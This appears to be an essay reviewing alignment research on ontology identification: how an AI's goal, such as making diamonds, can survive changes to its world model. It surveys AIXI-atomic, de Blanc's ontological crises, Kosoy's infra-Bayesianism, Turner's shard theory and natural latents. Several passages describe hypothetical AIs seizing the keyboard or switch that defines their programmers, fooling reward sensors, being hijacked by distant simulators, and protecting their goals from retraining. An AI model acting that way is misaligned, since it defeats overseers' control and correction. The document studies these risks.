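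Writing a more elaborate function of the agent's inputs would still require a world model. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may require goals that users can specify. Each of these functions assigns a number to a history of actions and observations. In principle one of them would do, because the averaged utility *u′* also depends only on actions and observations, and it leads to the same choices as a utility function over latent variables. But calculating *u′* requires the world model and the original utility function. To write a function that takes webcam frames and returns the expected amount of diamond, the designers would have to supply a model of the world behind the frames and a way to find diamond in it.

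### An agent that believes only in atoms

If designers cannot read arbitrary programs, they could restrict the agent to hypotheses that they can read. Yudkowsky calls the result AIXI-atomic. He imagines its programmers working in about 1910, knowing about atoms but not about protons, neutrons or quantum mechanics. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms in one fixed format, which records each atom's type as a number (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms it is bonded to. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on LessWrong, allows these universes up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years, so the agent can simulate everything its programmers could see and far more.

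The thought experiment makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the programmers have added enough special rules to classical physics to reproduce everything observed so far. Without such rules, classical physics implies, for example, that a hot oven gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths (the "ultraviolet catastrophe"). The second assumption is that the agent knows where its computer sits in each simulated universe, and how simulated light that reaches the webcam turns into data.

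The utility function is now easy to write. For each universe *W*, $D(W, a)$ is the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms after action *a*. The agent ranks its actions by the expected value of this count, given its evidence *E*:

$$EU(a) = \sum_W P(W \mid E)\, D(W, a)$$

In a universe of classical atoms, this agent should make a great deal of diamond. In the real one, it will eventually see results that no simple arrangement of classical atoms predicts, such as a uranium atom splitting into two lighter ones. Physicists concluded from results like these that atoms have parts. AIXI-atomic cannot reach that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus and Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses an agent already has. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is probably a classical universe in which an enormous computer,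 made of classical atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam.

This hypothesis predicts extremely well, despite sounding absurd, because the simulation inside it uses the correct physics. Checking the agent's forecasts would therefore not reveal the error, which shows up only in the count of diamonds. According to the hypothesis, a diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern in the giant computer's memory and adds nothing to *D*. Only carbon in the outer universe, where the computer stands, has any value. The agent will choose its actions for their effects in that outer universe. On Arbital, Yudkowsky leaves open what it would do.

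The obvious repair is to add nuclear and quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses. But *D* still looks for atoms of type 6. It finds none in the new universes, so it returns 0 for them whatever the agent does. If the agent gives these universes a total probability of *p*, then

$$EU(a) = p \times 0 + (1-p)\; E[D \mid a, \text{atomic universe}]$$

Only the second term depends on the action, and the factor $1-p$ is the same for every action. So as long as $p$ is less than 1, the agent ranks its options as it would if $p$ were 0.

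For example, suppose *p* is 0.999999 and the agent has two plans. The first would turn a mountain of coal into ordinary diamond, and would make 5 units of diamond if the universe were atomic. The second would make no ordinary diamond, but would make 6 units in an atomic universe. The plans score 0.000005 and 0.000006, so the agent leaves the coal alone, even though it is almost certain that the universe is nuclear. An agent that gave nuclear universes no probability would make the same choice, because its scores would be 5 and 6.

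An agent that gives a class of universes zero probability therefore behaves the same as one whose utility function is constant across them. Yudkowsky describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon, which has no smaller parts. Teaching it better physics would change its beliefs but wouldn't improve its behaviour.

Learning the goal from examples can lead to the same problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines programmers who label outcomes by how much diamond they contain and write a tool to find the atoms in the system's first world model. When the system develops a nuclear model, the tool may find no atoms in it. The system is then indifferent between all the outcomes in its best hypothesis, so it acts on the remote chance that fundamental carbon exists somewhere.

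### Carrying the goal to a new model

A chemist who learned about protons would start counting nuclei with six of them as carbon. Yudkowsky calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem. Rebinding means redefining a utility function over a new ontology so that it still tracks the same external facts. Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc with first defining the underlying problem, in 2011. Soares regarded de Blanc's work as a preliminary study. Around 2015, Yudkowsky knew of no candidate formula that would make an agent rebind as common sense suggests.

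Programmers today could define carbon by its protons, but like the programmers of 1910, they would be relying on a model of physics that may not be final. People have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may underlie them. Even a complete and correct physics might not contain anything that exactly matches "atom". Soares compares atoms in a quantum model to water in an atomic model. In both cases, something in the model corresponds to the word, but the correspondence may be convoluted and have many edge cases.

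A real agent would have too little computing power to track every atom, and this might make rebinding easier. It would use what Yudkowsky calls a multi-level map, with wings in its model of an airliner for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry, and nuclei for designing a reactor. Designers could attach the goal to the upper level, where "diamond" is a hard, sparkly substance, and let the agent work out what the substance consists of. The discovery of protons would then change only the link between "diamond" and the levels below. The *Ontology identification* tutorial suggests that a formal theory of such maps might solve the part of rebinding that involves no question of values. When it was written, nobody had proposed such a theory, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Later research on natural latents addresses part of this problem.

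Limited computing power also makes the problem arrive sooner. The hospital's system lost track of "infection" by learning more medicine, but a system can lose track of its goal without learning anything new. If it finds a more efficient way to store what it already knows, the parts of its model that programmers labelled "carbon" may come to represent something else. A learning system will probably make many such revisions before it discovers a new particle, so designers could face the rebinding problem in systems less exotic than the giant atomic computer.

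In 2016, Pärnpuu did not yet consider this a practical problem, because programmers could intervene by hand. They either designed a system's representation and left it fixed, or let it change during testing. Pärnpuu's example of a harder case is a gene-analysis program that reads about new discoveries on the internet and revises its idea of what a gene is, even though its programmers worded its goal in terms of the old idea. Yudkowsky also allows that programmers might keep up if a system's algorithms were fixed and its representation changed slowly enough for them to read each update. He lists ontology identification among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice. That assessment depends on people being able to read the system's representation, but a neural network's representation consists of unlabelled numbers.

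### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Rebinding also raises questions that the original goal doesn't settle. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, which makes it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds, so it is unclear whether a diamond maximizer should count it. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon with any number of neutrons, but he knew about neutrons when he wrote it. The programmers of 1910 didn't, so they gave carbon the number 6 and specified nothing about isotopes. Their agent could learn everything about carbon-14 and still not know whether to count it, because that depends on what the programmers would have wanted.

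Few people care much which kind of carbon an imaginary agent uses in its diamonds, so Yudkowsky turns to the example of chimpanzees. Someone who has met only human beings and objects such as rocks can easily sort the world into people and everything else. Then they learn that minds depend on brains, and that brains have parts with different functions. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human being. It can plan and feel empathy, but it lacks language that can nest sentences inside other sentences. People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

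If an AI whose goal refers to "people" redefines the word in terms of brain regions and abilities, it will have to decide whether chimpanzees count fully, partly or not at all. It could do this during what its engineers regard as routine maintenance of the world model, without anyone asking it for a moral judgement. Yudkowsky suggests separating out a formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and having the AI flag the edge cases for a person to decide.

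How much this leaves for people to decide depends on how far the ontology shifts. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, Armstrong gives a car painted a new colour as an easy case, because it is plainly still a car. For extreme changes of ontology, he says it is really not clear what to do.

An AI cannot extract the missing judgements from factual labels alone. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of how a method could learn the right translation from a limited set of human answers to objective questions if that translation depended on human values, which the designers had deliberately kept out of the data. One reader replied that the values came from the assumption that a true boundary exists. That assumption may be harmless for diamonds and graphite, but for chimpanzees it presupposes that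 there is already an answer to how much they matter.

The natural way to handle such cases is for the AI to ask its programmers, but its goal then has to specify who they are. If the goal describes them as objects made of carbon atoms, an AI that has just replaced atoms with quantum fields in its model of the world may be unable to find anyone to ask. An error in ontology identification could thus disable the procedure meant to correct it. The designers could instead define the programmers by an input, such as whatever someone types at a certain keyboard, but then the AI would have a reason to take over the keyboard.

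Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes this in the comments on Arbital. An AI must have learned somehow what a programmer was, and he sees no reason why it couldn't use the same method again under its new physics. He thinks it more likely that its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. He considers writing a goal directly in terms of a fixed ontology an obvious dead end, and suspects that the diamond example makes people take this approach seriously only because diamond is so easy to define. When he pressed people at MIRI, they fell back on a subtler argument that he had not seen in print. He still believed there was a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world.

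Christiano's criticism limits what AIXI-atomic proves. The example shows that a definition written in a fixed ontology fails, and Soares's version shows that a learner fails if it depends on a fixed tool for reading its first world model. Neither shows that an AI would fail if it went back to its original evidence and worked out again what the labels refer to. Soares calls this approach promising, though he thought it needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. Relearning would probably handle "programmer" well enough, since a change in physics doesn't make it much harder to tell who is sitting at the keyboard. It would not settle how much chimpanzees matter, because the original evidence doesn't determine that.

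### How people and animals manage

People seem to get through changes of ontology without solving any of this. Physicists stopped believing that atoms were solid and still cared about their food and their children. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God, still wants to help the poor, and finds a new reason to do so in a moral theory. Others have a harder time, such as the people Yudkowsky mentions who learn that everything is made of atoms and conclude that love and persons cannot be real. He suggests that evolved desires respond to the mind's built-in representations of people and landscapes, and that imagining a cloud of atoms does not trigger those desires. Most people who have this worry still care about their friends.

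Other animals can seek sugar without knowing any physics or having a definition of sugar, because their tongues and noses react to the chemistry of what they eat. These senses are much harder to fool than eyes, so a photograph of a meal doesn't satisfy anyone. Eating also uses up the food, so animals have to find more. A designer could copy this by giving a machine a sensor that reacts to diamond itself and letting the machine build its world model around the sensor's signal. The model could then change completely without affecting the sensor.

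This is a good reason to doubt that an AI needs a definition of its goal that works under every possible physics. Humans are even stronger evidence, because people also care about things they will never perceive, such as the happiness of a friend who vanished years ago. Ordinary learning in a brain with very limited computing power has produced goals about the outside world that survive large changes in how people describe it, so any argument that this is impossible must be wrong.

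The sensor itself is less help to the designer of a diamond maximizer. Its signal is still an input, so a capable enough agent has a reason to fool the sensor. Animals rarely fool their own tongues, but chemists have done so with artificial sweeteners. Unlike food, a diamond also isn't used up by being tasted, so a machine rewarded for the taste could return to the same stone forever. To make it want more and more diamonds, the designers would have to reward it for stones it isn't touching, which it can keep track of only in its world model.

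Natural selection also had no control over which goals people kept when their ontology changed. Soares points out that people can learn that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and still see no reason to object to contraceptives. They have kept their own goals, not the ones that selection favoured. A designer who wants diamonds would be in the same position, and could end up with a machine whose goal survived every revision of its physics but had never been to make diamonds.

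## Proposals for carrying a goal from one world model to another

Researchers have proposed translating a goal after an agent's world model changes, restricting the agent to models in which the goal already has a meaning, and trying to train the goal into the agent without ever writing it down. Each proposal fails at a different point.

### A map between the old model and the new

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) treats translation as a matching problem between two small models. In what he calls a finite-state model, the world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state, which produces an observation. A matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and a matrix *A* lists the probability of each observation in each state.

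The programmers have written a utility function $U_0$ over the states of the old model, but the agent now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

A good map should make the two models behave as alike as possible. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, written here as ψ, from the old model to the new. The agent can now predict the result of an action in the new model by a detour: translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The detour should give nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe.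 De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that minimizes the total disagreement:

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, added up over all the states. It is zero when the two agree. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which makes the sizes of the matrices clash.)

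In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and it settled on several different maps. The table below shows the best one, with made-up utilities in the last column to illustrate the averaging.

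| Square in the new model | Old square it maps to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old squares were worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |

The agent can see the ends of the corridor, so the map must match the old ends to the new ones. If it sent new square 5 to old square 3, it would predict "neither end" where the new model predicts "right end", and *D* would be infinite, as it is whenever a prediction rules out something that happens. The middle squares match less well. In the new model, a step right from square 3 leads to square 4. By the detour, the agent starts on old square 2 or 3, steps to old square 3 or 4, and lands on the correct new square 36% of the time. This adds about 1.0 (the negative logarithm of 0.36) to the total. Some error is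 unavoidable because four squares cannot behave exactly like five.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models, and the search takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors change. In practice, he expects programmers to give an agent a whole family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before switching it on. Every hypothesis would then have a utility, whereas AIXI-atomic had none for the nuclear universes.

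Kosoy considers Wentworth's pointers problem very similar to de Blanc's, with a person's model in place of the old one and an AI's in place of the new. But de Blanc's method doesn't carry over directly, because it requires both models to have the same possible observations and actions, and a nurse's eyes, for example, don't provide the same observations as a hospital computer's sensors.

The method also fails for some of the things people value most, because behaviour can identify a state only if the state makes a difference to behaviour. Suppose a sealed box holds a red or a blue card, and the agent prefers red, but nothing it can ever do or see depends on the colour. A map that matches red with red gets the same score as one that matches red with blue, because de Blanc deliberately ignores how the states are labelled. The friend who vanished ten years ago could be in the same position as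 the card.

### Looking for diamond in a readable model

De Blanc's programmers can read both models, whereas AIXI accepts any program as an explanation. On his Arbital page, Yudkowsky suggests limiting the form of an agent's hypotheses without greatly limiting what they can describe.

One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a causal graph with a fresh copy of its variables for each moment and arrows from each moment to the next. These networks can simulate any computer with bounded memory, so the agent could still believe almost anything. The arrows would let designers refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", which they cannot do with an arbitrary program. But the best network might simulate another program that has the diamonds hidden inside it, as before. Yudkowsky therefore hopes for a richer language of objects, causal relations and nested categories, in which the simplest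 hypothesis that predicts well might already include a category for diamond.

The designers would still have to find that category among hundreds of thousands of others. If they understand the language well enough to guess how it would represent carbon, they could search for clusters of six particles of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. Repeating the search after every revision of the model would keep the goal attached to the right category, unless the revised physics contains no such clusters. The search can also return the wrong set of things. This description, for example, leaves out carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons.

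Alternatively, the designers could show the AI pictures of diamonds and have it look for whatever causes the pictures. They wouldn't need to specify any physics, but every picture has many causes, including the lamp, the lens and the person who set up the camera. When several candidates fit, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI ask its programmers which one they meant, especially if the candidates lead to different plans. The AI could identify the programmers in a similar way, as the cause of what appears on a certain keyboard input line.

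### Distant simulators

A goal that refers to causes depends on what the AI believes the causes are. *Probable environment hacking*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes how a superintelligence in a remote part of the universe might exploit this by simulating a vast number of AIs that receive the same keystrokes as the real one. The real AI couldn't tell whether it was simulated. Since most AIs in its position would be, it would conclude that the superintelligence was the most probable cause of the keystrokes, and it would interpret an instruction to serve the people at the keyboard as an instruction to serve the superintelligence.

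Christiano noticed this problem after Rolf Nelson made a less general suggestion. The simulator never sends the AI anything, so the damage comes entirely from the AI's own reasoning about what such a being would do. The problem arises only if the AI asks where in the world its observations come from and has a goal that depends on its beliefs about its surroundings. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences that care what happens here and that choose as though their decisions were linked to other agents' predictions of them. Running so many copies would take a lot of resources, but the simulator would gain influence over everything the real AI goes on to build, which could be worth far more.

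The worry extends to any predictor that weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many short programs simulate whole universes, that some of these universes will contain agents with preferences, and that those agents have an incentive to influence anyone who predicts in this way. Suppose describing one simulated copy takes 10 more bits than describing the original. Each copy then has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, but a trillion copies together outweigh the original by about a billion to one.

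*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions what it would mean for the beings inside a program to search for universes where someone relies on this method of prediction. No computer can run the method in full, so these beings could not use it themselves or simulate anyone who does.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why a former sceptic now partly accepts the argument. The method has no built-in assumption that the predictor is inside the world. Its observations could come from anywhere, even the inside of a star, so it needs extra bits to specify a sensor on a robot on an inhabited planet. Simulators would copy only the places where someone makes important decisions, so a hypothesis that includes simulators can leave out most of those bits.

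The essay then lists what the simulators would need: a universe with simple laws, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, enormous computing power, and a strong wish to influence other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them. The essay's author guesses that the attack fails in practice.

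That seems the right bet, given how many assumptions have to hold at once. The commenters still disagree over whether mathematics can rule out the attack. One pointed to a limit on the total prediction error of a computable version of the method. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay within that limit by predicting perfectly for years and then making one false prediction when it matters most.

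The practical advice in *Probable environment hacking* doesn't depend on settling this. Designers should try to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act with full autonomy. They should also be wary of any design in which a change in the AI's beliefs about its surroundings alone could cause a catastrophe. A physical switch that the programmers press would provide a check, because no distant simulator can press it. But the switch is an input, so tying the AI's goal to it would give the AI a reason to take control of it.

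### A coarse model that every hypothesis must fit

Kosoy's proposal removes the need to find a translation by requiring every hypothesis to include one. The designers write a single coarse model that contains the things they value and leave many of its probabilities open. Every hypothesis the agent may entertain is a more detailed version of that model, with a map that assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. The coarse model has a reward for each of its states, so each hypothesis's map also assigns rewards to its detailed states.

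Suppose a hospital's coarse model has two states, "infected" and "clear", and a reward of 1 for each week the patient is clear. In this model, a treatment clears an infection within a week with an unspecified probability between 50% and 90%. One detailed hypothesis has two strains of bacteria, and the map assigns both to "infected". The treatment clears strain A 60% of the time and strain B 85% of the time. Both probabilities lie within the permitted range, so the hypothesis qualifies. The agent can go on to learn about strains, inflammation and immune cells without ever having to work out what "infected" now corresponds to.

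Kosoy's framework is called infra-Bayesianism because of the open ranges. It allows a hypothesis to contain a set of probability distributions, whereas ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires exactly one. The detailed hypotheses can be ordinary Bayesian ones.

Kosoy sees this as an answer to the puzzle of how someone's values can depend on a wrong model. People learn, so their starting point is a range of possible models, not a single one. On this view, a physician in the 1600s could have cared about sickness and health in a coarse sense that left the causes open, with the four humours as one hypothesis among many.

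It is hard to choose how wide the ranges should be. In the hospital's model, a strain that the treatment clears only 20% of the time falls outside the range, so the agent could never believe in it, however many patients failed to recover. Wider ranges avoid this, but if the designers allowed every probability from 0 to 100%, the coarse model would put almost no constraint on what "infected" means, and the word could refer to nearly any group of states in a hypothesis.

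Two hypotheses can also differ only in their maps and agree about everything the agent will observe, so no further evidence would distinguish them. Under one, a healthy carrier of the bacteria might count as infected, and under the other as uninfected. Kosoy lists as an open question what guarantees a learner could have when its hypotheses are ambiguous in this way.

An earlier paper, Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), provides a guarantee for a more limited case, in which an agent never perceives its reward but can estimate it at any moment through some experiment, which may be costly. For example, a blood culture can detect an infection that a doctor can't see. The paper bounds the agent's regret, the reward it loses by having to learn about its environment. The result doesn't cover the customer whose name is supposed to be on a spacecraft, because there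 is no experiment to run after the launch.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI serving someone else should adopt that person's prior as well as their utility function. This creates a puzzle, because an AI can learn someone's values and prior from their behaviour only if that person acts fairly well by their own standards. An AI with the same values and prior would then seem to have no way of doing better than the person.

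Kosoy answers that the AI has different inputs and outputs. A hospital's AI could share all of a doctor's initial beliefs and still treat patients better because it sees every test result and can watch forty beds at once. Greater intelligence can count as the same kind of advantage, because Kosoy treats a programmable computer as one more instrument that the AI can operate and read. The doctor may believe that a drug's effect follows from certain equations but be unable to solve them. The AI runs the calculation and takes the answer as an observation, so it can in effect consider hypotheses too complicated for the doctor to use.

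Another of Kosoy's theories, presented with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, uses no fixed physical vocabulary. Each hypothesis describes physical states in its own terms and combines these with beliefs about computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. If a person's mind is a computation, an AI could recognise it in a universe of atoms or of quantum fields without defining "person" in terms of either. The theory fits diamonds less well, since a diamond doesn't seem to be a computation.

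The strongest objection in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, written a year after its publication, is to the theory's monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not take place. People often have such preferences, for instance when they want no mind anywhere to be in agony.

### Training the goal in

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) proposes letting the AI form its own concept of diamond and using rewards to make it care about that concept. Turner describes step by step how this might go, but stresses that many of the details are invented. He aims for an AI that makes a great many diamonds rather than a pure diamond maximizer, which he considers unnatural and extremely hard to build.

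A large model first learns to predict images, text and other data, and picks up the concept of diamond along the way. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers use reinforcement learning, in which reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. They reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. If "a diamond is nearby" is the simplest feature in the model that separates the rewarded cases from the rest, training should tie the robot's behaviour to that feature.

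Turner calls the result a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. To make the robot want more diamonds, the trainers offer it gambles. It gets a penalty for taking two diamonds for certain and a reward for taking a 50% chance of five. They then set it harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, always with a diamond at the end. Its world model keeps growing during this time, but the concept of diamond keeps leading to reward, so training has no reason to replace it. Once the AI understands how training changes it, it will protect its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds. (In the story it also kills everyone. Turner allows this because he is testing only whether designers can choose what an AI will pursue.)

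In this story, nobody has to define diamond or find where the model represents it. Turner points out that people come to want diamonds without settling questions of purity or molecular structure, and he expects the AI, like them, to aim at typical examples.

Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that training on diamonds alone produces a robot that walks towards diamonds and never learns to think. Training on tasks that require thought will also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond-related goal may turn out to be about glitter, cut stones, or being close to a diamond. When the AI becomes able to reflect on these goals and reconcile them, small differences in how it does so could produce very different results. For example, Soares notes that people who could never kill a hundred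 thousand others one at a time might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person could decide to care more about distant victims or less about those nearby.

In the comments, Turner agrees that the diamond shard may fail to form properly, and calls this one of the main ways he expects the plan to fail. But he sees it as a question for research, since simple changes to training might fix it. He also asks why the AI would end up wanting glitter instead of diamonds when it could want both. If the diamond shard is strong when the AI settles its final goals, it will steer the AI away from any goals that would produce no diamonds.

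This last argument assumes that the shard is already about diamonds. A shard for something that merely resembles diamond would defend itself just as well. The contrast cases exclude only the substitutes that the trainers think of and can tell apart from diamond, so a fake that fools the trainers would earn the same reward as a real diamond. Turner argues that the robot learns what to approach while it is still too simple to know that it has trainers, so it cannot yet exploit their mistakes. He expects occasional mistaken rewards to do little harm.

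The defence therefore depends on whether what the network learns early in training persists, which another commenter questioned. The commenter suggested that each training step changes a very large network only slightly, and may strengthen every feature that would have helped to earn the reward. The network would then keep several representations of what was rewarded, not just the first one it learned. The commenter was very uncertain about this, and added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might cancel the effect. Turner thinks researchers could check on existing systems whether the diamond concept and the diamond shard form early in training.

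Soares and Turner also disagree about what a success would be worth. Soares regards the diamond problem as an exercise in aiming an idealized mind at a precise target, and he thinks a training recipe that half worked wouldn't teach anyone how to do that. Turner answers that "use deep learning" is good advice for someone building a vision system, even though it doesn't explain how the finished system will work. Turner's standard is more sensible if the aim is to get a machine to make diamonds. But his recipe doesn't let designers predict how the goal will carry over to a world model unlike any that appeared in training.

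Turner lists this among his open questions. An AI trained as a robot may later learn that it is a program running across a server farm. Much of its training rewarded it for being near diamonds, and Turner doesn't know whether the motive to be near them would still work once the AI no longer believed it was in any one place.

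## Natural latents: when concepts are guaranteed to translate

Changes of world model would be less dangerous if some concepts were bound to appear in every good model. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, presents the hypothesis that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small part of the information about themselves, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. Under this hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will also learn approximately the same concepts. If that is true of "diamond", an AI should still have a variable for diamond after it revises its physics.

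The best everyday evidence that people form similar concepts is that children can learn words at all. *Natural Latents* (2024), an introduction to the theory by Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, considers a one-megabyte picture, or 8 million bits. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ such pictures, and a rule could divide them into dogs and everything else in any way. Someone learning an arbitrary rule would need about that many labelled examples, but people usually need only one to five. They must have learned nearly all of the distinction before anyone said "dog", by noticing patterns that other people notice too.

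But people have similar brains and lives, so this doesn't guarantee that an AI will share their concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, proves what else must be true before a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another.

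### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose Alice, a person, and Bob, an AI that is supposed to serve her, each have a world model. Both models cover two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which could be readings from two sensors or the contents of two halves of a room. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may explain the observables with quite different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob.

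Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. Solving the pointers problem requires such a function, from the variables in an AI's model to the variables a person values. Two conditions determine whether Alice can be sure.

A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

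$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between two sets of rolls. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one set by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, since people usually introduce a latent to explain why the observables are correlated.

A latent is *redundant* if each observable is enough to determine it, which means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

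$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant.

The main theorem is that a latent that mediates between the observables determines every latent that is redundant across them. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything Alice calculates from $X_1$ alone is independent of anything she calculates from $X_2$ alone. But she can calculate her latent from either one and get the same answer, so her latent is independent of itself, which means it cannot vary. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

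Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator. She is guaranteed a translation from any mediator Bob might use if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so the theorem guarantees the translation. Conversely, suppose she is guaranteed a translation whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use $X_1$, which is a mediator because someone who knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which makes it redundant and therefore natural.

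The translation requires only that Alice's latent be redundant and that Bob's mediate. Alice's latent must also mediate because otherwise it could be trivial. A constant, for example, is redundant and translates into every model, but it carries no information.

A natural latent therefore contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant latent. Two agents who both use natural latents over the same observables have the same latent under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to the next theory. The programmers of AIXI-atomic would have wanted to check this for "carbon" before anyone discovered protons. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new one has latents that explain how those parts are related, any natural latent from the old theory will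 carry over.

### A shared coin and a noisy copy

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result, *S*, on two cards. They then toss a separate coin for each card and write that result on it too. The cards are $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Alice's latent is *S*. *S* is a natural latent because each card shows it and nothing else connects the two cards.

Bob may use something more elaborate, such as everything written on the first card. His latent has four possible values, and Alice can read *S* from any of them. Any mediator Bob chooses has to reveal *S*, because if it left *S* uncertain, the first card would still provide information about the second. If Alice's latent is instead the whole first card and Bob's is *S*, hers still mediates, but it doesn't translate into his because no function of *S* can recover the extra coin on the first card.

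The guarantee disappears if the copying is unreliable. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit, and let $X_2$ be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of the two bits can occur. A redundant latent must have the same value for $X_1 = 0$ as for $X_2 = 0$ and $X_2 = 1$, because $X_1 = 0$ can occur with either. The same is true of $X_1 = 1$, so the latent is a constant. But the bits are still correlated given a constant, so it doesn't mediate between them, and they have no exact natural latent.

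*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this failure to older results in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information two observers can each extract from their own observation while being certain to agree. In 1975, Aaron Wyner measured the information in the simplest latent that mediates exactly. Mutual information, the amount that one observation reveals about the other, always lies between these two quantities. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

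| How often the two bits agree | Certain agreement (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Simplest exact mediator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

A copying error once in 200 tosses barely reduces the mutual information, but it leaves no information that both observers can extract with certainty. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so exact natural latents will be very rare outside textbook examples. The theory is useful only if approximate ones are good enough.

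### The size of the error

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has an approximate version, which uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone looks at it and 0 bits afterwards. Let Λ be an approximate mediator and Λ′ an approximately redundant latent. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{med}$ is the information that the observables still share when Λ is known. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the largest entropy that Λ′ can have when one of the observables is known. The uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ then satisfies

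$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

If both errors are small, the translation is nearly certain. Conversely, the translation can be nearly certain only if Alice's latent is nearly natural.

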